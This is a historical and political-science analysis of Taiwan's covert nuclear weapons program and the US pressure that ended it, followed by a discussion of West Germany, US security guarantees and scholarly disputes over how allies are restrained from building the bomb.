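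The United States learned of Taiwan's nuclear weapons project almost at once. In June 1966 a history professor with friends in the security bureaucracy told the American embassy in Taipei that Chiang himself was driving it. Cables in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr 1999) show that Taiwan was then negotiating to buy a reactor from the West German company Siemens. The embassy did not believe the purchase was civilian and asked the State Department to block it. The department declined in March 1967, reasoning that possible weapons research did not matter as long as the contract required international safeguards.

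The sale failed because Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised Chiang on science, persuaded him that the military's $140 million plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States. Some officers later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997). The expectation of American opposition had influenced the decision before Washington objected, but the effect lasted only about two years.

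In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt research reactor, the Taiwan Research Reactor, which began operating in April 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Reactors of this kind make plutonium efficiently, and India used a reactor of the same model to produce the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Taiwan also tried to buy a reprocessing plant from the United States in 1969, but the Nixon administration refused. Taiwan then used equipment from several Western suppliers, including American ones, to build its own small reprocessing plant, which officials called the "hot laboratory", along with a plutonium chemistry laboratory and a factory that could make twice as much fuel as the reactor needed. Surplus fuel matters because inspectors will not notice that a rod has been removed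 from a reactor if they never counted it going in.

American protection was shrinking over the same years. Washington withdrew its destroyers from the Taiwan Strait in 1969 and cut annual military aid from $30 million to $7 million in 1970. After President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, the United States reduced its garrison on Taiwan from about 8,000 troops to 4,619 in 1974 and 2,584 in 1975. It removed the nuclear weapons it had kept there in 1974.

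Months after the Beijing visit, the State Department asked the CIA how likely a Taiwanese bomb was. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, published the CIA's answer, an intelligence estimate from November 1972. The analysts judged that Taiwan was then aiming for the ability to make and test a nuclear device. The Canadian reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. The analysts were in effect describing hedging, in which Taiwan would seek the ability to build weapons but probably not test or stockpile them, since doing so could provoke Beijing and alienate Washington.

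Officials disagreed about how firm this intention was. In April 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that Taiwan had no plans "at present" to develop weapons systematically, though the department's scientists admitted that a lack of hard evidence proved little. By autumn 1974 CIA analysts thought Taiwan was running its program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

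### Two promises about reprocessing

The first warning about a larger plant came in November 1972, when a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing one with a German firm. American officials lobbied both governments against it, but at first they told the Taiwanese only that the plant was uneconomic and hard to safeguard. In late January 1973 the department authorised its ambassador to say that some governments might suspect a weapons program. Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan replied that his government had made no decision, but the Taipei Times (1999) reported from declassified documents that Taiwan had already signed a contract. A Taiwanese atomic energy official had called the plant small, but other information suggested a capacity of 50 tons of fuel a year.

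The German firm withdrew under pressure from the German foreign ministry. On 8 February, a day after the Americans learned of the withdrawal, Shen told the ambassador that Taiwan had decided not to buy. Burr leaves open whether the withdrawal forced this decision. If it did, Taiwan had promised not to make a purchase that was no longer available.

By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a similar plant. In November Washington sent what it called a study team of diplomats and nuclear specialists to Taiwan's installations. The team told Shen it had picked up hints that some in his government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen answered that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, who took part in the visit, refused to guarantee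 that nobody in Taipei would nudge the government back towards weapons work. He advised Washington to take any new evidence straight to Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and Chiang Kai-shek's son, who became Taiwan's real ruler when his father died in 1975.

In the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant, this time with a Dutch firm, and Rudolph Rometsch, the head of safeguards at the IAEA, found signs at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research that worried him. In early September the State Department, which now claimed "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort to acquire the technology, demanded that "no reprocessing take place on Taiwan". The Americans also threatened to harm the wider relationship, including security ties.

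Taiwan promised in a note of 12 September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Ambassador Leonard Unger then met with Chiang Ching-kuo, who tried to blur the issue but eventually committed to ending all reprocessing research, peaceful or otherwise. A few days later the cabinet made the promise public. Washington had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance, so that the matter would stay open.

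In October Premier Chiang offered to host American scientists at Taiwan's expense and let them work anywhere in its nuclear program. Unger thought that stationing them there permanently might imply dissatisfaction with the IAEA's inspectors, and he later suggested periodic visits by expert teams instead. Chiang's offer may have been sincere, but he would also have had good reason to make it if he wanted to reassure Washington while protecting secret work, since he would still have known where the visitors were working.

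### The exit from the fuel pond

The promise of September 1976 lasted less than four months. In early January 1977 the State Department learned that the institute was still in touch with the Dutch firm. Later that month an American team inspected the facilities in Taiwan and explained that Washington was becoming more restrictive about some kinds of research. The institute's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes", the embassy reported. Unger said the team's findings confirmed his suspicion that the institute was carrying out a government decision to acquire the means to build a bomb. One of the main concerns was the hot laboratory. American diplomats had reported in 1973 that it would produce a few grams of plutonium a year, while a Taiwanese official had put the figure at about 300 grams. Even at 300 grams a year, producing enough for one Fat Man core would take about twenty years,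 so the laboratory's main military value was in teaching people how to produce plutonium.

In March an official whose name the State Department has withheld, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American colleague in Tokyo about a more alarming discovery. The reactor's used fuel cooled in a pond, where inspectors could count it. The inspector had found an exit from the pond that the safeguards did not cover, through which someone could have removed rods without the agency noticing. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) reports that inspectors detected attempts to use the spent fuel elsewhere. But according to the Tokyo cable, as Burr summarises it, the agency had so far found no diversion, and Taiwan's lack of cooperation was more to blame than any fault in the safeguards.

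The Carter administration then decided to change the whole direction of Taiwan's nuclear research, and its demands of 26 March 1977 went well beyond reprocessing. Taiwan was to suspend the reactor, send all its plutonium to the United States, stop enrichment and heavy-water work, and avoid any activity that the two governments, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive. The plutonium included a small quantity that the United States had earlier supplied for experiments. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) reports that, while earlier protests had usually gone to the foreign ministry first, the State Department addressed these demands to Chiang Ching-kuo and enclosed a draft of the reply it wanted.

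Chiang gave way in April. Taiwan ended the Dutch deal, closed the hot laboratory and shut down the reactor, telling all but a few of the institute's staff that the stoppage was for routine maintenance. Unger thought the leadership was making an "honest, albeit reluctant, effort to comply". He had also heard rumours of discontent among the nuclear managers, and urged Washington to help the moderates by responding generously to their requests about civilian power reactors.

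In December Washington set its terms for restarting the reactor. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) shows how specific the demands had become, and most of them blocked a particular way of cheating. Taiwan was to ship all the used fuel to a site that the United States chose. Until then the IAEA would measure each batch in the pond, watch workers move it to dry storage and seal every storage position. Taiwan could keep no more than about 50 fuel elements in the pond at a time, a quarter of the reactor's core, which limited how much unsealed fuel could go missing at once. It could not analyse samples of used fuel until the two sides had agreed how to tell analysis from reprocessing, because both processes begin by dissolving the fuel. The United States also kept "unlimited access" to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

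Washington wanted to convert the reactor to uranium enriched to about 20 percent. Enriched fuel yields less plutonium because it contains less uranium-238, from which plutonium forms. While the two sides prepared the conversion, the reactor could run on natural uranium for up to two years, with extensions by agreement.

### Lasers and a threat to the power stations

In July 1978 another American team visited the Chungshan institute, the military body where the program had begun, against the wishes of its director, General Tang. The team learned that a scientist had been working on laser isotope separation, which uses precisely tuned lasers to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. It could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

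The State Department answered on 5 September by sending Unger a letter from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (State Department, *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit*, 1978). Vance accepted that Taiwan had not tried to evade the 1977 agreement, since nobody had been sure whether it covered the laser work. Washington now ruled that it did. Vance warned that another case would have "drastic" consequences and would oblige the United States to consider ending all nuclear exports to Taiwan, including those for the power stations it was building. In the accompanying talking points, the department complained that the laboratory designed to make plutonium metal, which has few civilian uses, was still unchanged after 15 months.

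Unger delivered the letter to Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, and had never seen him so annoyed. Chiang said that Washington should take his word, and that it was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He attributed this treatment to Taiwan's vulnerability and its unique relationship with the United States. Within a week he replied that his government was not researching enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production and had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". State Department officials found the reply highly reassuring. They told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, that they had no evidence of a weapons program, though some projects needed close scrutiny.

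Washington threatened to cut off nuclear exports to Taiwan in 1973 and 1978 but, as far as the declassified record shows, never did. After each discovery, Taiwan made a new promise and the supplies continued. A Taiwanese planner could reasonably conclude that, if detected, he would lose his current project and perhaps some months of the reactor's operation. This was much less than the threatened loss of fuel for Taiwan's power stations. Each discovery also showed Taiwan what American officials had noticed and which explanations they accepted.

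### The plant that the teams did not find

In January 1979, days after the United States recognised Beijing, a senior official told a defence symposium in Taipei that Taiwan should develop nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting disagreed strongly. An American team visited in May, found the institute's staff highly cooperative and apparently saw nothing suspicious.

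The reactor meanwhile kept making plutonium. In June 1982 the two sides agreed on a plan to ship its used fuel to the United States, but a declassified American paper records that the reactor was still discharging 180 rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. At that rate, the stored rods had taken about eleven years to accumulate and were probably most of the fuel the reactor had ever used. With so much used fuel on the island, a government that wanted separated plutonium needed only a plant to extract it.

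In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of the armed forces, ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, explains that Taiwan's military doubted it could hold out longer than that against a Chinese attack. Taiwan did not plan to build a stockpile or carry out a test explosion, which the island was too small to hide. Its engineers relied on computer simulations, experiments with high explosives and tests of weapon parts that produced no nuclear explosion. They intended to put the bomb in a modified fuel tank under a fighter aircraft. Taiwan was also building a secret and fairly large reprocessing plant.

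Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear institute, had led the work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. He told Cheung that the CIA invited him to lunch while he was training at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1969 or 1970, and that he declined without knowing who the caller was. The agency tried again in 1980, and from 1984 he was a regular informant. A case officer he knew as Mark met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei, asked him to confirm what the agency had learned elsewhere, and had him photograph documents. Accounts that credit Chang with exposing the program in the 1970s are therefore wrong, and Albright and Stricker infer that the United States had at least one other source then.

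Chang has given several reasons for helping the Americans. He took seriously the threat by Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, to use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 strengthened his view that the program had to stop. At the launch of a book about his life, he said he had also feared that "politically ambitious" people would misuse his research (Taipei Times, 2017). Albright and Stricker write that the Reagan administration decided to act in 1987 because Chiang Ching-kuo was dying, Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections, and the administration feared that Hau would try to seize power and order the production of weapons.

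In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States, and Chiang died the same month. The Reagan administration immediately pressed his successor, Vice President Lee Teng-hui, to end the program, and Lee gave written guarantees. Taiwan shut down the research reactor, and the Americans removed the heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium. American specialists oversaw the dismantling of the reprocessing plant, which Taiwan filled with concrete. Titles in a list of declassified files published by ISCAP (2014), an American panel that reviews secrecy decisions, refer to decommissioning the reactor in March 1988, shipping the heavy water in May and June, and visiting Chungshan institute sites in October. Taiwan also barred nuclear work from military programs and classified military work from nuclear programs. By the end of the year Washington had no significant concerns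 left, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*.

Experts who spoke to Cheung believed that the program was near completion, although Burr reports that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Taiwan's engineers may have been close to finishing a weapon design, but they had no fissile material to put in it.

Many in Taiwan still regard Chang Hsien-yi as a traitor. Chang Jung-feng, who worked on Lee's national security team, told the Taipei Times that the defection left Taiwan's forces without a significant deterrent. Albright thinks that a successful program would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led Washington to reduce its military aid.

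### What inspectors could see

In the 1970s, IAEA inspectors checked a government's records against its fuel rods and relied on seals and cameras between visits. They did this better in Taiwan than the later relapse might suggest. Because Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, the agency set out to inspect every nuclear site on the island. After the 1977 discoveries, it added cameras at the reactor and examined the used fuel. It did this despite an awkward legal position, since China had taken Taiwan's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and the agency was under pressure to end its contacts with Taipei.

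The American teams mainly wanted to know what the work was for. They could talk to scientists, read research plans and ask why the research reactor had so little research to do. In this way they concluded that much of the institute's work suited a weapons program better than a power program, and they found the laser project, which might not have shown up in any account of declared material. They also had intelligence from elsewhere, such as the reports from the Netherlands about the reprocessing contract. Because they belonged to the government that approved reactor exports to Taiwan, their objections were harder to ignore than the agency's.

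Inspections still missed a great deal. Taiwan hid equipment for making heavy water. Simulating an explosion takes only computers, and testing a weapon's explosives requires no nuclear material. The United States had won unlimited access to nuclear facilities, but Taiwan read this as excluding military sites that it did not describe as nuclear. Albright and Stricker judge that ambiguities in the 1977 agreement allowed such interpretations, and that the agreement failed on a technical level to stop the work. Albright also told Cheung that Taiwan's civilian cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that American officials did not know how to get past them.

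Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each visit has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden project. If the chances are independent, five visits have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding it at least once, which is a strong reason to go back every year. But if the project is in a building that the teams never enter, the chance is zero however often they visit. Teams that follow the same itinerary and hear the same explanations each time are closer to this second case. Chang helped because he knew about the places that the teams did not visit, and he gave Washington evidence that Taiwan could not deny.

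The 1988 settlement also reduced how much the United States had to detect. The 1977 agreement had left Taiwan with a working reactor, a growing stock of used fuel and a promise to convert the reactor. The ISCAP list shows that American officials were still writing about assistance for the conversion in December 1987, although in 1977 they had allowed two years for it. Once the reactor was shut down and the heavy water was gone, Taiwan could no longer make plutonium there, and the used fuel left the island over the next few years.

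### Dependence without a treaty

President Carter announced on 15 December 1978 that the United States would recognise Beijing on 1 January 1979. The Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) gives the rest of the timetable, under which American forces would leave Taiwan by 30 April 1979 and the defence treaty would end by 1 January 1980. Washington won its most complete concession from Taiwan in 1988, eight years after the treaty had ended, so its leverage that year did not come from the treaty.

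Energy is part of the answer. The United States was the main supplier of enriched uranium for Taiwan's power stations, and in 1982 its Export-Import Bank agreed to lend $858 million, three quarters of the financing, for a fourth nuclear plant (Multinational Monitor, *Exim Bank Boosts Taiwan*, 1982). Taiwan was also less able than South Korea to buy elsewhere. When West German companies sought reactor work in Taiwan in 1980, their government consulted Washington, which replied that Taiwan's non-proliferation assurances to the United States would have to cover the German equipment too. Few governments wanted to offend Beijing by dealing with Taipei, which may be part of the reason a French reprocessing sale failed in the early 1970s.

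Arms sales also gave Washington leverage, because Taiwan still relied on American weapons after 1979 and the United States could vary the supply. On 17 August 1982 the United States told Beijing that it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, and on the same day President Reagan signed a secret memorandum on how to interpret that commitment, as the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan’s Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan* recounts. A leader who has already decided to end a defence treaty will find it hard to use the treaty as a threat. Weapons, fuel and export licences need fresh approval every time, so a government can withhold them when an ally misbehaves and release them when it complies. This leverage did not require an embassy. In November 1989 Taiwan's unofficial office in Washington was still supplying non-proliferation assurances for American nuclear exports, and Ellis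 (1989), an official at the office's unofficial American counterpart, passed one of them on to the State Department.

Albright and Stricker conclude that Taiwan disarmed although its conflict with China was unresolved and it did not fully trust the United States to protect it. If it had refused, it would have lost reactor fuel, critical imports for its industry and armed forces, and its closest ally. Mike Weber, the former State Department official who wrote *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, argues that the weakening of American protection was the main reason the program lasted so long, and points out that Taiwan renewed it after losing American recognition and the defense treaty. The two arguments are compatible, because the loss of protection explains why Taiwan kept trying, and dependence on American supplies explains why it gave in when the Americans had the evidence.

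The 1988 case is not a clean test of leverage without a treaty, because Lee had only just taken office, the Americans had an insider's evidence, and they were demanding that Taiwan close facilities rather than just make another promise. Lee may also have been glad to see a project under General Hau's influence end, though that is a guess based on Lee's position at the time.

Because the United States was courting Beijing, it had a stronger reason to restrain Taiwan than it had with most allies. A Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked the new relationship with China or drawn the United States into a war over the island. In October 1976 Chinese diplomats complained privately that Washington was helping Taiwan's nuclear ambitions, and a senior State Department official found the complaint "perturbing". The two powers later exchanged some information about Taiwan's nuclear work at meetings under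 the name "Opera Organizations".

The same courtship also made Taiwan afraid enough to want a bomb. In 1974 Chiang Ching-kuo wrote to President Ford asking for reassurance about the defence treaty, and Ford made a general commitment to Taiwan's security. When Chiang asked again a year later, Ford offered only a "prudent regard for the vital interests of your people". After the 1977 crackdown the American embassy warned against complacency, because Taiwan's fears would keep giving some officials an argument for nuclear weapons. Washington kept inspecting Taiwan's laboratories but did little to ease those fears.

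## Threats of abandonment and security guarantees: West Germany and the scholarly dispute

Taiwan kept returning to nuclear weapons work partly because American protection was shrinking. West Germany had one of the strongest guarantees the United States ever gave, with American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil, yet its leaders explored getting a bomb in the 1950s and did not sign the NPT until November 1969. Scholars dispute the case because it bears on whether allies stop in response to a leader's promise to stay or its threat to leave.

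In the conventional account, a security guarantee substitutes for a bomb, because an ally that trusts the leader to defend it has little reason to pay for its own deterrent. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses the West German case to argue that this account is limited and that the leader may also have to threaten an ally with military abandonment. Lanoszka doubts that such threats can end a program, because he thinks fear of abandonment is what makes allies want the bomb.

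### What Bonn wanted

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons, in return for regaining its sovereignty. The promise covered only production on West German territory, so it left open a joint project abroad. When President John F. Kennedy asked Adenauer whether he still stood by the promise, he said that he did, as long as circumstances remained unchanged. He claimed that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had endorsed this reading, but a 1962 State Department study could not confirm it.

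Adenauer had already seen circumstances change in 1956. The Eisenhower administration wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. A NATO exercise the year before had simulated a nuclear war over alliance territory that caused more than five million West German casualties. In July 1956, *The New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Arthur Radford, wanted to cut the American army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would leave Germany within four years.

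In October 1956 Konrad Adenauer moved his minister of atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to the defence ministry. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. American officials knew the three governments were cooperating but were unsure how far the work involved weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power. Bonn's only known attempt at a bomb therefore ended because France withdrew, not because of American pressure.

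Lanoszka thinks the timing supports his view that troops matter more to allies than words or nuclear weapons. Soldiers on the ally's territory can help hold off an invasion, and an attack that kills them makes it hard for the leader to stand aside. A promise of nuclear retaliation is less convincing because the leader would have to risk its own cities to keep it. The Soviet threat explains the timing less well, since Bonn's relations with Moscow were improving in the years before 1958.

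After 1958 West Germany hedged by resisting early drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, asking for a share in NATO's nuclear weapons, and building up a large civilian nuclear industry. The political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that within several years West German power stations would produce enough plutonium each year for 200 bombs.

Scholars still dispute how much of this was a search for a bomb. In *Strategic Gossip*, Bollfrass describes a 1969 British intelligence review that began after French officials warned of secret West German reprocessing projects. The draft report found no evidence of a military program and judged that one would be technically difficult. Bollfrass thinks political scientists have exaggerated West German ambitions in three ways. They report only confirming evidence, mistake joint projects with allies for a wish for an independent arsenal, and combine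 the intentions of the 1950s with the industrial capacity of the 1960s. He accepts only that Bonn may have briefly explored taking part in the French program. He dates this to 1959, after de Gaulle had, by Lanoszka's account, ended the joint project.

Gerzhoy's theory needs the stronger reading, since a leader cannot coerce an ally into giving up a plan it does not have. The evidence fits a reading between the two. Adenauer's government took a real interest in a joint weapon for about two years, and its successors kept their options open without a weapons program. West Germany is therefore a better test of how a leader ends hedging than of how it stops an active program like South Korea's.

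### What Washington offered and threatened

The main American offer in the early 1960s was the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries. It would have given West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own. Bonn supported it firmly, but almost nobody else did. Britain wanted to keep its own deterrent, and de Gaulle saw the plan as a way of tying Europe to the United States. The Soviet Union came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that allowed such sharing. The Johnson administration quietly dropped the idea between late 1964 and early 1965. In 1966 it turned to a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies without nuclear weapons could receive information and discuss policy but not make decisions.

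Washington also tried to use its troops to put pressure on West Germany, though mainly to get money. The foreign-exchange cost of keeping American forces there rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962, and the United States wanted Bonn to offset it by buying American weapons. In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the West German defence minister privately that the troops could stay only if the payments continued. A day later he greatly weakened that threat by promising publicly that all six divisions would remain for as long as West Germany needed them.

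Bonn kept the American troops but fell behind on its offset payments. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, it paid $267 million of $1.14 billion. Under a 1967 settlement, the United States withdrew 35,000 troops and West Germany agreed to further offsets. Lanoszka concludes that American leverage over this ally was weak even on a question of money. Blankenship (2018), however, finds in *Promises under Pressure* that Washington extracted significant contributions from its allies in the 1960s and 1970s, above all from West Germany and South Korea, because both were geographically exposed. The two findings are compatible if Bonn paid a great deal but less than it had promised.

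Blankenship also explains why a bloc leader would make Rusk's two statements within a day of each other. Like Snyder, he sees a conflict between reassuring an ally and keeping leverage over it. He argues that a leader can ease this conflict by making its assurances conditional, and that the condition is more convincing when voters at home want the troops back and the ally faces a serious enemy.

By then the proposed NPT had become the main test of Bonn's intentions. West German officials disliked its permanent division of states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, and they feared that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would spy on their nuclear industry. They won several changes. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, would carry out the IAEA's controls, and the treaty would run for 25 years before its members decided whether to extend it. The United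 States also accepted that a future federal European force could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

The bluntest American threat on record came in February 1968. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in the West German parliament, that if West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, also a Christian Democrat, did not sign. The Social Democrat Willy Brandt became chancellor after the autumn 1969 election and signed on 28 November, 21 months after Rostow's warning. Parliament ratified the treaty in 1975.

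### Whether the threat worked

In Gerzhoy's theory, as Miller (2016) describes it in *Article Review 50*, an ally in a dangerous region can never be certain that its leader's protection will last, so it wants a bomb as well as a guarantee, however much the leader reassures it. The leader therefore has to threaten to abandon the ally if it continues its weapons program and promise to maintain or increase protection if it stops. Whether this succeeds depends on how much the ally relies on the leader for its defence. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. They included allies that hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons, where reassurance should have been most likely to work.

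For West Germany, Gerzhoy relies on Rostow's warning and on a change in Kiesinger's language. During 1967 the chancellor went from seeming hostile to the treaty to privately assuring American officials that West Germany would not obstruct it. Gerzhoy attributes this change to heavy American pressure.

Jonas Schneider, a specialist on West German nuclear policy, disputed Gerzhoy's account in the same journal, in their exchange *Correspondence* (2016). Lanoszka draws on Schneider's research for his own rebuttal. According to Schneider and the historian Makreeta Lahti, the Johnson administration had chosen patience and friendly persuasion over ruthless methods. Barzel's memorandum to Kiesinger about his meeting with Rostow did not mention the threat. West German leaders had by then decided not to build their own bomb, so Rostow was warning them against something they did not plan to do. Lanoszka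 suggests that Kiesinger's hostile language in 1967 may have been a bargaining tool to win changes to the treaty.

The timing further weakens Gerzhoy's case. Kiesinger had softened his position before Rostow spoke, and had admitted as early as 1966 that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty. The Nixon administration mostly stood aside in 1969, and according to one American document, the absence of pressure reduced emotional resistance in Germany.

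Yet some of Lanoszka's own evidence supports Gerzhoy's argument. In mid-1968 Egon Bahr, Brandt's main adviser, wrote that refusing to sign would isolate West Germany from its allies and, more seriously, strain relations with "our protector, the United States". Brandt feared that nobody would be prepared to defend the country. Kiesinger said in 1969 that there was nothing to be done against a superpower and that West Germany would have to sign. These politicians expected to lose protection if they refused. In the stopping rule, an ally acts on the loss it expects, whether or not an American official has stated the threat. Lanoszka and Gerzhoy disagree partly over whether an unspoken threat is still a threat. Lanoszka calls this pressure diffuse and denies that it amounted to coercion, while Gerzhoy treats it as central to the case.

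### How fear of abandonment can work in both directions

Lanoszka objects more generally that a threat of abandonment increases the fear that motivates the program. One can answer this objection by splitting that fear into two estimates. Let *a* be the chance that the leader leaves even if the ally gives up its program, and *b* the chance that it leaves if the ally continues. If protection is worth *P* to the ally, continuing reduces the expected value of that protection by (*b* − *a*) × *P*. The ally weighs that loss against *V*, the value of the program.

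Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection is worth 40 and the program 10, and that the leader is sure to detect the program. An ally that puts the chance of abandonment at 0.1 if it stops (*a*) and 0.5 if it continues (*b*) expects to lose 0.4 × 40 = 16 by continuing, so it stops. Now suppose it learns that the leader plans to bring its troops home, and raises *a* to 0.4. The expected loss from continuing falls to 0.1 × 40 = 4, so it keeps the program. The ally fears abandonment more than before, but its own behaviour now has little effect on whether abandonment happens. The program has probably also become more valuable, which makes stopping even less likely.

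The same arithmetic shows why an unconditional promise can fail. If the leader convinces the ally that it will stay whatever happens, *a* and *b* are both close to zero, and the ally can keep its options open without penalty. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, reaches this conclusion from the West German and South Korean cases. He argues that relying on guarantees alone, or on threats alone, is likely to push the ally into hedging under the leader's protection, and that the two work together as reward and punishment.

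In 1956 Adenauer feared that the Americans would leave no matter what he did, which in these terms is a high *a*. In 1963 Rusk's public promise showed Bonn that they would stay whether or not it paid, which is a low *b*. The NPT gave Washington one clear act by which to judge West Germany, and Bahr's memorandum suggests that he saw a difference between signing and refusing.

Lanoszka gives reasons to doubt that the American threat of abandonment was believable. Ending a treaty alliance takes a long political process, frightens other allies, and may invite the enemy to attack. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how successive American administrations tried and failed to withdraw their troops from Europe in the first decade of the Cold War, hoping that a stronger France and West Germany would take over. West German leaders knew that American presidents wanted to leave, which made abandonment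 plausible, but they could also see that none had managed it.

Washington's decision to abandon the Multilateral Force points to a related weakness in Gerzhoy's theory. Miller notes that Gerzhoy first presents troops and consultation as the assurances that matter. But on Gerzhoy's own account, Bonn showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons after that decision, although most of the troops remained in West Germany. Bonn seems to have also wanted a share in nuclear decisions, and the theory does not specify in advance how much of each assurance an ally needs.

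### Economic dependence

Lanoszka prefers economic and technological levers to military ones because they do not increase the ally's fear of abandonment. He expects sanctions to work best when they block the materials, credit and technology that the ally needs for nuclear power. He also cites Daniel Drezner's finding that states rarely sanction allies but, when they do, win more concessions from them than from enemies.

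West Germany had less to lose from such sanctions than most American allies. Its economy was recovering fast, its nuclear industry was among the most advanced in the world, and the United States needed its help with the balance of payments. Economic leverage achieved little in the offset dispute, but the dispute is an imperfect test because Washington never tied the payments to West Germany renouncing nuclear weapons. The case supports Lanoszka's claim that coercion was difficult, and it offers no evidence that economic pressure stops programs, because it did not stop West Germany's.

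South Korea is his stronger example. He credits the country's non-military dependence on the United States with helping to end its program, but calls South Korea an easy target because the program was primitive and Washington was eager to show that it opposed proliferation. Gerzhoy's theory emphasises the wider alliance, and Seoul's retreat after the broader American warnings supports it. Seoul's later relapse supports Lanoszka. The weapons work ended around the time Reagan promised to keep the troops in place, which fits Korda's combination.

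### When protection covers the threat

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that an unprotected state can usually acquire a bomb only if it is strong enough to deter its enemies from attacking while it builds one. A protected state runs less risk of such an attack but also has less need for the weapon. If its protector shares all its serious security threats and can counter them, the state is unlikely to want a bomb. The allies most likely to build one are therefore those whose protector covers only some of the threats they face, because they have a reason to want a bomb and some protection while they build it.

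Miller objects that this theory cannot explain West Germany's interest in a bomb. West Germany's one serious threat was the Soviet Union, which also threatened the United States, and Washington gave West Germany perhaps the strongest security commitment in American history. If the theory were right, Adenauer should have had no interest in a bomb.

Debs and Monteiro's theory could still hold if a protector must be present to count as "able to counter" threats. The United States could deter the Soviet Union in 1956, but Adenauer doubted that its army would still be in Germany in 1960. That reading would weaken the theory's predictions, though, because a protector that seems able to counter a threat one year may seem unable the next. For Lanoszka, the thing to measure is the ally's fear of abandonment, which should rise when the protector decides alone on a large troop withdrawal. Researchers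 can check whether nuclear activity follows such withdrawals. By that test, South Korea supports him well, but West Germany does so only partly, because Adenauer reacted to a reported plan that Eisenhower did not carry out.

### Causes inside West Germany

The treaty divided West German politics along party lines. Kiesinger led a coalition of Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and Social Democrats. Strauss, who led the Bavarian party and was by then finance minister, threatened to resign and bring down the government if the government accepted the treaty. Opponents called the NPT a "superpower diktat" and compared it with the Versailles treaty. Brandt, as foreign minister, wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and the Soviet bloc treated West Germany's signature as a test of whether he was sincere. Brandt signed the treaty within weeks of becoming chancellor, in a coalition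 without the Christian Democrats.

Lanoszka regards this change of government as the decisive step. The political scientist Etel Solingen has a similar but broader theory that leaders who seek growth through foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons, while those who rely on nationalism and self-sufficiency are more drawn to them. She applies it only to the years after the NPT, but Lanoszka thinks it could explain Brandt too.

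The election affected when West Germany signed more than whether it signed. Kiesinger had already concluded that the country would have to sign, so a Christian Democratic government would probably have done so later, perhaps after winning more concessions. Brandt's reward for signing was also largely better relations with Moscow, so American rewards and punishments were only part of his calculation.

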